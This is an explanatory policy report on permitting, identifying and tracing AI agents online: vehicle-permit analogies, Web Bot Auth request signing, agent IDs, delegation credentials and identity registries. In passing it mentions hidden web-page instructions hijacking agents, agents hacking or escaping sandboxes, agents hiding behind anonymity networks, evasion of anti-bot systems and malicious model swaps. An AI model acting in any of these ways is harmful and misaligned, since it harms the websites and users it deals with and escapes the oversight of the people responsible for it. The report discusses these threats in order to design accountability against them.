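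A number plate combines two of the five demands. It is an identifier that anyone can read, and the state's register links it to an owner. California also marks the car as autonomous on its registration card, which is a form of disclosure. An agent could likewise send a number with every request, and an authority could keep a record of who is behind it. But text is easier to copy than a metal plate, so people could fake an agent's number, as they do caller numbers and the sender lines of emails, unless someone authenticated it.

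### Where the internet is unlike a road

California lists each test car individually. Under its fee scale, registering ten million Muse agents would cost Meta about $50 million and require an entry for each. A car also lasts for years, while an operator can create an agent for one errand and delete it minutes later. An agent permit would therefore have to go to an operator or a product and cover any number of copies.

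Copying also makes suspending a permit less effective. Police in California can impound a car that operates under a suspended permit, and its owner would have to buy another. Someone who runs an open model can copy it in minutes at almost no cost. An order to stop would work on hosted agents such as Muse and Dots, but it would do little to stop agents that people run themselves.

A road permit applies only in the state that issues it, so Cruise could lose the right to run driverless cars in California and still test in Arizona. The Lisbon booking involves a user in Chicago, a hotel in Portugal and a cloud computer that could be in a third country. If each country required its own permit, a routine errand might need three. California's rule for trucks could be a partial solution. Up to 400,000 of the 500,000 required test miles with a driver may come from other jurisdictions if the manufacturer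 files the same reports for them. Countries could accept one another's agent tests on similar terms, but they would first have to agree on what to report.

Police can see that a car has no driver and read its plate. An undeclared agent looks like a person's browser, and usually only the website's operator is in a position to notice it. Many operators would also be less neutral than a police officer. An online shop that wants to keep agents out has a reason to report every one it notices, so an authority could not treat each complaint like a police notice.

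California approves where and how a car may drive, not each version of its software, which avoids much of the problem of approvals becoming obsolete with frequent updates. An agent permit could work the same way, even if the underlying model changed every few months. A new model would need no approval if the agent kept the same powers, but the operator would have to apply before the agent could make payments, log in to accounts or work unattended for longer. This method is riskier for agents because a new language model may be much better at hacking than the old one, even if the operator only wanted the agent to shop better, whereas a software update is unlikely to give a car abilities other than driving. The operator would therefore also have to apply if a new model scored much higher on dangerous-capability tests.

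Safe test areas do exist for agents, and for simple errands they are cheaper than a test track. A developer can build a mock hotel site and let an agent book a million rooms on it. The mock site can't include every trick that dishonest people will later invent, but test tracks are also incomplete, since they can't reproduce every street in San Francisco. Hacking is harder to test safely because an agent that is good at breaking into systems may also be good at breaking out of its sandbox, whereas improving a car doesn't help it escape from a track.

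### Wheeler's case against licences

In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, rejects licensing as the main way to regulate AI. The essay responds to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had asked Congress for an agency to license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities". Altman proposed licensing the developers of powerful models, not agents, but Wheeler's reasons apply to permits more generally.

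Wheeler draws on experience with more than three million FCC radio licences. A licence inherently excludes everyone who lacks one. In Wheeler's account, the FCC originally issued broadcasting licences partly to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The holders gained economic power from the licences, turned it into political power, and used that to get their obligations weakened or removed.

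This argument is weaker against a permit like California's. Two nearby radio stations can't use the same frequency without interfering with each other, so a licence for one keeps others off that frequency. California doesn't limit the number of vehicle permits, and the DMV must approve any application that meets the requirements. The cost of meeting them could still exclude people. Meta could easily provide $5 million in security for an agent, but the hobbyist in Paris could not.

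Wheeler also warns of "pirate AI". Unlicensed radio stations are easy to set up, and the FCC closed one that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Free open models make unlicensed AI just as easy to set up. Wheeler described these models as less powerful but good enough for many uses, and by July 2026 Hugging Face could use one to analyse the attack on its own systems. This objection is stronger for agents than for radio. The FCC finds pirate stations with direction-finding vehicles, which works because a transmitter reveals its location whenever it is on, but an agent can send its traffic through an anonymity network, as one did in the AISI incident.

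Instead of licences, Wheeler wants behavioural standards for every AI provider and a new federal agency to enforce them. The essay's example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC did not regulate the toy's design but required the signal to meet its criteria. This is close to compulsory certification, so Wheeler's alternative could still include checks before a product goes on sale. A standard for agents might forbid any agent to use credentials that its user did not supply. Compliance would be harder to establish than for the toy, whose signal a laboratory can measure once, because an agent's behaviour can change with the next page it reads.

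### What carries over

California's system transfers best to AI agents where it regulates a company, and badly where it depends on a car being an expensive object in a known place.

| Element | California's rule for cars | Version for agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Driver, then no driver, then deployment | Reading pages, then logging in, then paying | Yes, for agents that a company hosts |
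| Controlled tests first | Simulated road conditions before public roads | Mock websites; for hacking, a sandbox that an assessor has checked | Yes for errands; for hacking, only if the sandbox holds |
| Financial security | $5 million for testing | An amount that depends on what the agents can spend or damage | Yes for companies; it would exclude most hobbyists |
| Number plate | One for each car, in a state register | One identifier for each operator or product | Only if others can't copy it |
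| Collision report | The full federal crash report | A report of listed events from the operator's logs | Yes, if the operator must also monitor |
| Mileage report | Miles in autonomous mode | Counts of payments, logins and messages | Partly, because tasks differ so much |
| Changes that need approval | New roads, areas, hours or speeds | New powers, or a large rise in dangerous abilities | Yes, with the added test of abilities |
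| Restriction and suspension | Fewer cars, a smaller area, or a full stop | Switching off payments, or the whole service | Yes for hosted agents; hardly for copies that people run themselves |
| List of individual vehicles | Plate, identification number and software version | An entry for every running agent | No |
| Impounding | Police take the car | Seizing a computer | No, because a copy can run elsewhere |

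California's definition of a manufacturer includes people who fit self-driving equipment to their own cars. Few people do this, so the state can require $5 million in security from all of them. Far more people can run an agent on a laptop, and a legislature that copied the definition unchanged would make most of them offenders. Exempting small operators would fix that, perhaps by requiring only registration, as for hobby drones. But the number of agents a person runs is a poor guide to danger, so an exemption by size would cover both a student with one shopping agent and a person with one agent that is good at breaking into computers.

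## How can a website tell which agent is calling?

A website can check the name in an agent's user-agent string, its network address and, for a few agents, a cryptographic signature. Most of these labels are easy to copy, and the signature is the hardest to fake.

### Names and addresses

Any program can send a website the name of a well-known bot, and scrapers have a reason to do so because websites often admit bots from companies they know. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, counted 16.4 million requests that falsely carried the name of Meta-externalagent, one of Meta's bots.

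An honest agent may also send a misleading name. Many agents use Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and some pages display properly only in recognised browsers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that an operator may therefore want its agent to present itself as Chromium, even if the operator also wants websites to recognise the agent's traffic.

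Some operators publish their bots' network addresses. OpenAI does this for OAI-SearchBot, and Google added addresses for user-triggered agents on 20 March 2026, according to its *Changelog*. A false address is harder to use than a false name because the website sends the page to the address it receives, so a sender who gave somebody else's address would never get the page.

Address lists can still mislead, because many agents run on rented computers. The cloud company publishes the addresses it owns, and an agent's operator then publishes some of the same addresses. According to Meunier and Major, little connects the operator's list to the firm renting the computers. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but that is slow and expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from earlier use.

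A website can also look up the domain name that belongs to a visitor's IP address. In *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, Willison (2025) did this for a program that identified itself as YandexBot and got back a name under Yandex's domain. The check works well for a search engine with its own addresses, but for an agent on a rented computer it might return only the cloud company's name.

An operator could instead agree on a password with each website, but it would have to do this with every site its users might visit. Signed requests avoid this because the website doesn't need to hold a secret.

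### How signing works

The operator first creates a pair of linked numbers called a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. It publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one.

OpenAI's agent signs with a method called Ed25519, which uses points on a mathematical curve. A computer can easily multiply a standard point *B* by a secret number *a* to get another point *A* = *aB*, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *a* from *A*. The public key is *A*, and the signer derives *a* from the private key. To sign a text, the signer makes a one-time secret number *r* and computes *R* = *rB*. It then computes *h*, a number that depends on *R*, *A* and every character of the text, and *S* = *r* + *ha*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *S*).

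The website computes *h* itself and checks whether *SB* = *R* + *hA*. The two sides match for a genuine signature because (*r* + *ha*)*B* equals *rB* + *h*(*aB*). If anyone has changed a character of the text, *h* is different and the check fails.

The IETF published HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), its standard for signing web messages, in February 2024. It specifies how to sign chosen parts of a message, but not which parts an AI agent should sign or where a website should find the key to verify the signature. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working out those details. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the group's main draft.

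Under the draft, an operator publishes its public keys in a file called a key directory, normally at a fixed location on its own domain. Castle, a security company, reproduced OpenAI's 2025 directory, which held one key with its ID, type, and validity period (1 January to 8 August 2025). An operator can replace a key without losing its identity because the website identifies it by the directory's address rather than by the key.

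Each signature must cover the name of the website or the full address of the page, so that nobody can reuse it on another site. It must also cover the address of the key directory, the key's ID, a creation time, an expiry time and a tag that marks it as a Web Bot Auth signature. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours of creation.

### One request from ChatGPT

On 4 August 2025 Willison asked ChatGPT agent, the successor to OpenAI's Operator, to visit a test page, and recorded the request that arrived. These are the lines that bear on the sender's identity, with the long values shortened:

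| Header line | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| User-Agent | Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; …) … Chrome/138.0.0.0 … | The sender is Chrome on a Mac |
| Sec-Ch-Ua-Platform | "Linux" | The browser runs on Linux, which contradicts the line above |
| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com | The domain that publishes the key |
| Signature-Input | sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent"); created=1754340838; keyid="otMqcj…"; expires=1754344438; nonce="_8jbGw…"; tag="web-bot-auth"; alg="ed25519" | The signed parts, in order, followed by the settings |
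| Signature | sig1=:1AxfqH…: | The signature itself |

The two times count seconds from the start of 1970. The agent created the signature at 20:53:58 UTC, and it expired exactly an hour later. A website can check such a request in six steps:

1. It reads the three signature lines and finds the Web Bot Auth tag.
2. It compares the times with its own clock. Willison's hosting company logged the request two seconds after the agent signed it, well within the hour.
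3. It fetches the key directory from chatgpt.com over an encrypted connection and finds the key whose ID begins with "otMqcj". It can save a copy for later requests.
4. It rebuilds the text that the agent signed, using the request as it arrived. The text has one line each for the site's name, the method (GET, which asks for a page), the path (/test-url-context) and the Signature-Agent value. A last line repeats the list of signed parts and the settings.
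5. It runs the Ed25519 check on that text, the signature and the public key.
6. It decides whether to admit, limit or refuse the agent.

The website's version of the text has to match the agent's exactly. SeatGeek, a ticket seller that wrote its own checking software, warns of several errors that make a genuine signature fail, such as including the part of the address after the question mark in the path, or putting a second pair of quotation marks around the Signature-Agent value. SeatGeek found such mismatches by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's reference program and comparing the results. A small hotel would probably leave the checking to the company that filters its traffic.

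Sometimes a website can't complete the check, for example because the key directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise websites to treat such a request as unverified, rather than as genuine or forged. A website that can't delay its responses can answer first and check afterwards, according to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. The website can then apply any penalty to the sender's later requests.

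### Copied signatures and stolen keys

A company that relays web traffic may be able to copy the signature from a signed request and reuse it on the same website. If the signature covers only the site's name, the company can use it to request any page or submit any form on that site until the signature expires. ChatGPT's signature also covered the request's method and path, so a copy would work only for the same kind of request to the same page.

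The signature did not cover the body, the part of a request that usually carries a completed form. If an agent signed the Lisbon booking in the same way, somebody who relayed the request could change the dates or the number of guests without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, the operator can compute a digest, a short code that changes if the body changes, and sign that too. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and computing a digest would slow down agents that send large files.

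ChatGPT's signature also included a nonce, a random value for one-time use. A website that stores every nonce can reject a copied request, but a large site would have to share that record among all its servers. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote to an IETF mailing list that the method might not be secure enough for this use, and proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carried it. A copy would then be useless on any other connection. The September 2026 draft does not require this.

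If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its directory and publish a new one. It can't alert websites that have saved the old key. The draft's sample directory lets websites keep their copies for a day, so the thief could keep signing as the operator until those copies expired.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from a particular directory signed the covered parts of the request. The hotel in Lisbon could recognise the same agent service next week, and a stranger could not pass for ChatGPT without the key. In terms of the five demands, this is an identifier that the operator issues to itself. Anyone with a domain can publish a key without the identity check that a government makes before issuing a passport, so Search Engine Journal's comparison of Web Bot Auth to a digital passport is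 inexact.

A valid signature doesn't show that an agent will behave well. A fraudster can set up a domain, sign every request correctly, and move to a new domain when websites start to block the old one. Meunier and Major accept this limit, because they designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. An honest operator's agent can also misbehave. If hidden instructions on a web page took over a signing agent, its requests would still carry valid signatures. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) add in *AI Identity* that a model can respond differently to the same input, so proof of what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave.

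A signature also doesn't show that the user consented. The group's charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes checking the identity of the person behind an agent. The hotel would learn that the request came from ChatGPT, but not that a woman in Chicago had asked for the room or set a $200 limit. It would need a delegation credential to learn that. ChatGPT's users also share one identity. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* marks the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning end users can control it. If the hotel blocked that identity because of one abusive customer, it would block every other ChatGPT agent user too.

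The purpose of a visit also remains unclear. The charter rules out a standard vocabulary for bots' intentions, and OpenAI gave the purpose only as "ai" in its 2025 directory. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card that describes their agent, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. An agent could also sign a statement of purpose with each request. The hotel would then know who made the statement, but not whether it was true.

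A signature doesn't prove that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, and argues for a separate test of whether a model is taking part. This may not matter much for a permit rule, since a script that books forty hotel rooms and cancels them does the same harm as an agent that does so.

A permit system could build on signatures. The authority would publish the directory address of every permit holder, and a website would verify a visitor's signature, then check its directory address against the list. A rogue agent could then no longer pass as a permit holder by copying its number, and the authority would judge agents' conduct, which signatures don't cover. Unsigned requests would remain a problem. Meunier and Major warn that a website can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, because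 people's browsers don't sign requests either.

### Who signs, and the state of the standard

OpenAI has signed ChatGPT agent's requests since 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the newer cloud browser in ChatGPT Work also signs its requests. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host websites, check its signatures automatically. But at launch this browser could not log in to websites or complete payments, so the hotel could have verified it but not received a paid booking from it.

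On 4 May 2026, Google published instructions for checking its signatures. It calls its use of signatures experimental and signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, under the name agent.bot.goog. It advises websites to keep checking addresses and user-agent strings as well, partly because the draft may change and partly because site owners have built their systems around those checks for decades. StudioMeyer's guide to Google-Agent says that Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a cloud browser for agents, also supports the method.

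The Web Bot Auth standard is unfinished and behind schedule. The IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025 and planned to send the authentication standard to its steering group by April 2026. That had not happened by 1 September 2026, when the main draft was published as an official working group document. That version expires on 5 March 2027.

The format is also still changing. In 2025 ChatGPT sent its Signature-Agent value as plain text, whereas the September draft requires a label in front of it. Websites may accept both forms, but a law that prescribed the exact format could soon be out of date. A legislature could avoid this by requiring a signature that others can check and leaving the format to a standards body.

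### How many agents declare themselves

Most agents did not sign their requests at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, in more detail than the earlier index of 67. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept those that could act with little supervision, were open to the public and had many users or an important developer. They ended up with 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business tools.

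Of the 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven had stable user-agent strings and published address ranges, which a website could check against each other. Six used user-agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's. Browser Use's developer advertised that the agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

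For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers also found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Makers of business tools generally left that duty to their customers. For 16 agents, the researchers found no clear statement about robots.txt, about CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep bots out), or about how the agent reached websites.

These figures describe what companies had documented, since the researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. If an agent disclosed itself but its maker had not documented this, it would still count among the 21. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also predates Google-Agent, Muse and Dots, so the count of one signing agent is already out of date.

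### Agents in the user's own browser

Signing suits agents that run on the operator's computers, where the operator can keep the private key secret. Other agents run on the user's computer, as a browser extension or as a browser with an agent built in. Their requests come from a home IP address with an ordinary Chromium user-agent string, and may use an account the user is already logged in to.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested how well such agents pass for human visitors. They built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, then sent seven agents through it about 1,000 times each. Five ran on the researchers' machines: OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran in the cloud. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers.

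The researchers recorded the details that a browser reveals about its computer, such as screen size and fonts. On the same Mac, Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use gave identical details, because those details mostly described the machine. No student's browser matched an agent's, but this may only be because the students used different computers. An agent on a student's own laptop might well have matched the student's browser. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven agents. The researchers were much better at identifying agents from their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. This method is statistical and matters mainly for enforcement.

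A developer could make a local agent sign its requests, but would have to decide where to keep the private key. If every copy of the browser held the same key, one user could extract it and sign anything in the developer's name. A separate key for each copy would avoid that, but it would let websites follow one person's browser from site to site. For this reason, Meunier and Major warn against keys that identify an individual. The developer could also keep the key on its own server and sign each request there, but the developer would then learn which sites the agent visited, and every page would take longer to load.

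A person and a local agent can also share a single visit. Suppose the woman in Chicago logs in to the hotel's site herself, lets the agent in her browser choose the dates, and presses the payment button. All the requests come from the same browser, address and account. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would have to specify which requests count as the agent's, and only the software on her computer would have a record of who did what.

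## How can an agent's actions be traced to a responsible person?

A signed request can show the Lisbon hotel that an agent came from OpenAI, but not which of OpenAI's users sent it. If a user books forty rooms through an agent and cancels them all, the hotel has to connect the bookings to a particular agent, and that agent to a person or company. Most proposals resemble car registration, where a number plate identifies the car and a register links the plate to whoever is responsible for it.

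### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's conversation with it. An aircraft's tail number similarly identifies one particular Boeing 747 rather than the type. The proposal builds on *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

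Numbering instances is useful because two copies of the same model can behave very differently. One may have a user who wants to commit fraud, and an attacker may have taken over the other with hidden text. With instance IDs, the hotel could block the agent that keeps cancelling and still serve everyone else who uses ChatGPT.

An ID consists of an identifier and some attributes. The identifier names the system and adds a string unique to the instance. Attributes can be any information that helps others decide how to treat the agent. The paper tentatively suggests including a document describing the system, a database of its known incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created. The ID would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when an agent controls critical infrastructure.

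The operator, which the paper calls the deployer, would issue the ID, because it can usually see when a user starts a new conversation. If the user saves the conversation and reloads it, the ID stays the same. If the user asks for a different answer and continues both versions, each version gets its own ID, with a link to the original. The operator would sign the IDs to prevent forgery. It would also have to tie each ID to a particular instance so that one agent couldn't present another's.

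Websites and other agents would receive the ID when they dealt with the agent, and auditors and regulators could get it later from records. These parties need not all see the same attributes. A hotel, for example, might see the operator's name and the system's incident history, while only a government authority could see who the user was.

The links between agents matter most when one agent creates others. Suppose a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates dozens of agents at several companies to do the calling. If the telephone company records each calling agent's ID, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and ask its operator for the user's account information. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the same user through network addresses, so IDs may only save time.

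A user can also break the links by copying the text of one conversation into a new one, which has no recorded parent. Someone who runs a model on a laptop has no separate operator to issue an ID. For such users, the paper suggests a free automated service that would issue IDs, much as Let's Encrypt issues the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. But an ID issued this way might not lead to anyone's name.

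The paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly with agents that move money or contact people. Services could limit how often an agent without an ID uses them but should still let it in, which makes the proposal much milder than a permit requirement.

### From the agent to a person

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper by several of the same researchers, uses the term "identity binding" for linking an agent or its actions to a person or company. Somebody first checks who that person or company is.

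A trusted intermediary could keep the person's name private and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations. Until then, the hotel might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. That person could be the user or a manager who oversees the agent. The identity could also belong to a company, such as an insurer that has agreed to cover the agent's mistakes.

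Existing tools can trace some of an agent's actions to a person. Banks must check who their customers are, so they can already link what an agent does in an account to a legal identity. Many other websites have only a pseudonym for each user. OAuth, a common standard for letting a program use an account at another service, gives the program a digital pass, called a token, that works only at that service. The token therefore can't be used to show that an agent that spammed a forum also cheated a hotel. Network addresses don't reliably identify people either, because they change and several people may share one.

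An ID could also carry certificates, which would only be as reliable as the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checks. A 2009 study found that websites TRUSTe had certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without its certificate. A rule that relied on certificates would therefore need somebody to inspect the certifiers.

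### Zittrain's labels and step limit

Tracing is hardest when the person who started an agent has forgotten about it. In the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, imagines someone spending $500 on an agent that harasses an enemy wherever the enemy appears online. The agent would carry on even if the user dropped the grudge.

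Zittrain proposes giving each agent a fixed number of steps, after which it would stop until a person restarted it. Others could read the limit, and might look more closely at an agent with a million steps. The idea comes from internet routing, where each packet of data carries a number called its time to live. Every router that forwards the packet reduces the number by one. When the number reaches zero, the router discards the packet, so a packet caught in a loop can't circulate forever.

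Zittrain also wants a label on network traffic to or from an agent. The label would let others reach the program or person responsible without making the person's name public. To encourage operators to use labels, the law could cap the damages they would owe if something went wrong.

The step limit would be harder to enforce for agents than for packets. Other people's routers reduce a packet's count, so the sender can't prevent it. An agent's steps mostly take place on its operator's computers, where the operator could reset the count. An agent could also get around the limit by creating a successor, unless the successor inherited only the steps that remained.

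For an operator that wants to comply, however, the limit is easy to follow and could be useful. Every test run in Anthropic's four break-ins involved about ten hours of active work or more, so a compulsory pause after eight hours would have given somebody a chance to notice the open internet connection. The drawback is that a Dot that watches apartment listings for weeks is less convenient if somebody has to keep restarting it.

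### A flight for up to $400

Suppose the woman in Chicago also needs a flight to Lisbon. She lets her assistant, an agent, spend up to $400 on it. The assistant hires a booking agent that another company runs, so the airline receives a request from a company that she has never dealt with. Delegation credentials would let the airline check that the purchase goes back to her permission. They might contain the following:

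| | Assistant's credential | Booking agent's credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the power | The woman, through her account provider | The assistant |
| Task | Find and buy one flight from Chicago to Lisbon in March | Buy one seat from Chicago to Lisbon on 12 March |
| Spending limit | $400 | $380, which leaves $20 for the booking agent's fee |
| Expiry | After 48 hours | After 2 hours |
| Power to hire other agents | Yes | No |

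Each credential also contains the public key of the agent that may use it. The purchase then takes six steps:

1. The woman approves the task on her phone, and her account provider signs the assistant's credential.
2. The assistant signs the booking agent's credential and sends it along with its own.
3. The booking agent finds a seat for $372. It sends the airline both credentials and signs the request with its own private key, so a thief who had copied the credentials could not use them.
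4. The airline checks the signatures, and confirms that the key listed in the assistant's credential signed the booking agent's.
5. The airline compares the powers. If *P*₁ is the set of actions that the woman allowed and *P*₂ is the set that the assistant passed on, then *P*₂ must lie entirely within *P*₁. Otsuka and colleagues call this rule scope attenuation: each delegation may narrow the powers but never widen them.
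6. The airline asks the account provider whether the woman has withdrawn her permission. If she hasn't, it sells the ticket.

If she changes her mind before the purchase, she revokes the assistant's credential. The booking agent's credential depends on it, so both stop working. The airline could subscribe to alerts instead of asking about each purchase. The OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for online identity, has a protocol that sends these alerts as soon as somebody withdraws access. An airline that does neither would accept the credentials until they expired, which is a reason to keep their lifetimes short.

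Revoking a credential doesn't cancel a ticket that the airline has already sold. Reversing the purchase would require a refund, or what Chan and colleagues call a rollback, a mechanism for undoing an agent's action.

### Where the chain can break

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for a chain like this one. OAuth works well if the assistant buys the ticket itself, and an extension can put the user and the agent in separate fields of the token so the airline can tell them apart. But if the assistant delegates to another agent, the companies have no common format for the chain or vocabulary for what each agent may do. If one credential permits "travel purchases" and the next "ticketing", the airline's software may be unable to determine whether the second falls within the first.

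Many organisations don't yet give their agents separate identities. In a survey by the software company Gravitee, which the same researchers cite, only 21.9 percent of organisations did, while 45.6 percent ran agents on shared keys. If the booking company used one key for all its agents, the airline would know which company had bought the ticket, but not which agent had bought it or for whom.

Checking that each credential is narrower than the one before it also doesn't keep total spending within the budget. The assistant could authorize two booking agents to spend $380 each. Both credentials would pass, but together the agents could spend $760. Somebody has to keep a running total, and the bank or wallet that pays is in the best position to do it.

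The chain can also be complete when the purchase is wrong. Hidden instructions on a web page might lead the booking agent to buy the $372 seat for a stranger, with valid signatures and a price within the limit. The airline could catch this if the credential listed the passenger's name. Detailed credentials are therefore safer, but the woman can't list everything she doesn't want.

The booking agent's operator may be dishonest too. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator that registers an agent, builds a good reputation, and then swaps in a malicious model. The paper proposes recording a fingerprint of the original model and comparing the agent's later behaviour with it. It also proposes a time limit on every delegation and a link to a responsible human. The evidence that the scheme would detect such a swap is a mathematical proof that depends on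 assumptions about the system, rather than a trial with real businesses.

When the chain is incomplete, an investigator has to reconstruct it from logs. The airline's log identifies the booking company, whose log should identify the assistant's operator, which knows the woman's account. No standard makes these logs compatible. If the booking agent runs on a stranger's laptop and keeps no log, the investigator may not be able to trace the booking any further.

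### Where the identity comes from

Every design has to tie the agent's identity to something that already exists, such as an account or a device. The choice affects how easily a banned operator can return under a new identity and who can find out the user's name.

The simplest way to trace an agent to a person is through the user's account with the platform that runs it. OpenAI could vouch for each Dot and give the hotel a number for it, without the user's name. An investigator could then ask OpenAI who holds the account. The answer would be only as reliable as the details the user gave when signing up, though a paid account is also linked to a payment method. This approach doesn't work for agents that people run themselves.

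Signed requests link an agent to a domain name, which identifies the operator but not the operator's customers, although a hobbyist's personal domain might reveal the user. A banned operator can easily move to another domain. Domains also expire, and a stranger who bought an old one could inherit its reputation.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a permanent identifier that doesn't depend on a domain. To register at the strongest two of the system's five levels, an applicant must control a physical chip or security token that the manufacturer has certified. Each device can support only one identity, so a banned operator would need new hardware to return at the same level. Agents such as Muse that run on virtual machines would normally qualify only for a lower level, because the cloud company may be able to create unlimited virtual chips.

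Drake's registry would work well for recognising a returning agent, but much less well for finding the person behind it. The central record omits the operator's contact details. Registrars, the companies that enrol agents, may collect them but don't always have to. An identifier could therefore link a hundred frauds to one another without revealing who committed them. Malware on the device could also use the device's key, so even the device's owner might be innocent.

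The draft gives nobody the power to revoke an identity, so an authority that issued permits would have to keep its own list of the identifiers with current permits. Drake submitted the latest version to the IETF as an individual in October 2026, and it isn't an IETF standard. The system is in beta, and Drake had tested the newest method of enrolling chips on only four chips. Drake also runs the registrar and both services that the draft lists as accepting its identifiers.

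A payment card network could instead rely on the identity checks that banks already make. It could give the assistant a substitute card number that works for only one flight, up to $400. The bank would keep the running total, which would prevent the $760 problem, and could identify the cardholder to an investigator. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that existing and proposed protocols support payments backed by proof of what the user intended. But a card scheme has no record of agents that make no payments, including those that broke into Hugging Face.

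A proposal from an August 2026 workshop uses a registry run by a third party. An agent would register under a responsible person or company and receive "pairwise pseudonymous" identifiers, meaning that each business sees a different number. This makes it harder for businesses to combine what they know about one user. The registry would record which person the numbers belong to, and a neutral custodian could hold that information until somebody obtained it through due process. A hotel might only check that the number was valid, while a bank could ask who had authorised a large transfer.

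*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) proposes a way to prove that a verified person is behind an agent without naming that person. A biometric check stops anyone but the user from operating the agent, and a blockchain records which user the agent belongs to. The agent then presents a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement would be that the registered program was running for its rightful user. A prototype checks such proofs in milliseconds. An investigator could learn the person's name only if the institution that verified them had kept a record of it.

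| Anchor | Does the website learn who the user is? | Could an investigator find out? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform account | Not unless the platform passes on the name | Yes, from the platform, if the account details are true | Covers only agents that the platform runs |
| Domain name | Not for a company's customers; possibly for a hobbyist | Perhaps, from the operator or the company that registered the domain | Cheap to replace, and can change hands |
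| Hardware key | No | Only if the registrar or somebody else recorded it | Identifies a device, not a person |
| Payment card | Not from the substitute number | Yes, from the bank | Covers only agents that pay |
| Registry with pairwise numbers | No, unless it asks and the agent permits it | Yes, through due process | Still a proposal |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Only if the verifying institution kept a record | A hijacked agent could still present a valid proof |

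The table covers only what the identity scheme itself reveals. An airline needs the passenger's name for the ticket whichever anchor the agent uses, but a newspaper or online forum may have no way to learn who is reading except through the identity scheme.

### What remains unproven

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed agent IDs and delegation and concluded that it was too early to judge whether these systems would be effective or practical at scale. The open questions included their cost, compatibility with existing systems, and resistance to tampering.

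Otsuka and colleagues were more pessimistic five months later. They identified five gaps they believe engineering alone can't close, including delegation over several steps and the hijacking or copying of agents with valid credentials. Another gap is that many organisations don't monitor their own agents. In the Gravitee survey, organisations expressed 82 percent confidence that they could govern their agents, but on average monitored or secured only 47.1 percent of their agents.

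The researchers also list cost, because nobody has measured what it would take to verify agents on a large scale. Most agents will never deal with one another, so far fewer pairs would need checking than the maximum of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* agents, or about 50 trillion for ten million agents. The researchers suggest reserving strong checks for risky decisions, which would make the cost much easier to bear. An airline can afford a few signature checks on a $372 ticket, even if a newspaper can't afford them for every page view.

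They also seem too pessimistic about delegation. The flight purchase needs only signatures and ways to compare limits and revoke permission, all of which exist separately. Companies still have to agree on a common format, which is difficult but has happened before on the internet. Intent is a harder problem, because no credential can prove why an agent acted. The airline could verify that the woman had allowed a purchase of up to $400, but not that the booking agent chose the seat for her benefit.

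## Can a website refuse agents?

The airline in that example wanted to sell a ticket, but other websites would prefer not to deal with an agent at all, however good its credentials. They can ask it to stay away, block it, or sue the company behind it, though an American appeals court made suing harder in August 2026.

### A request in a text file

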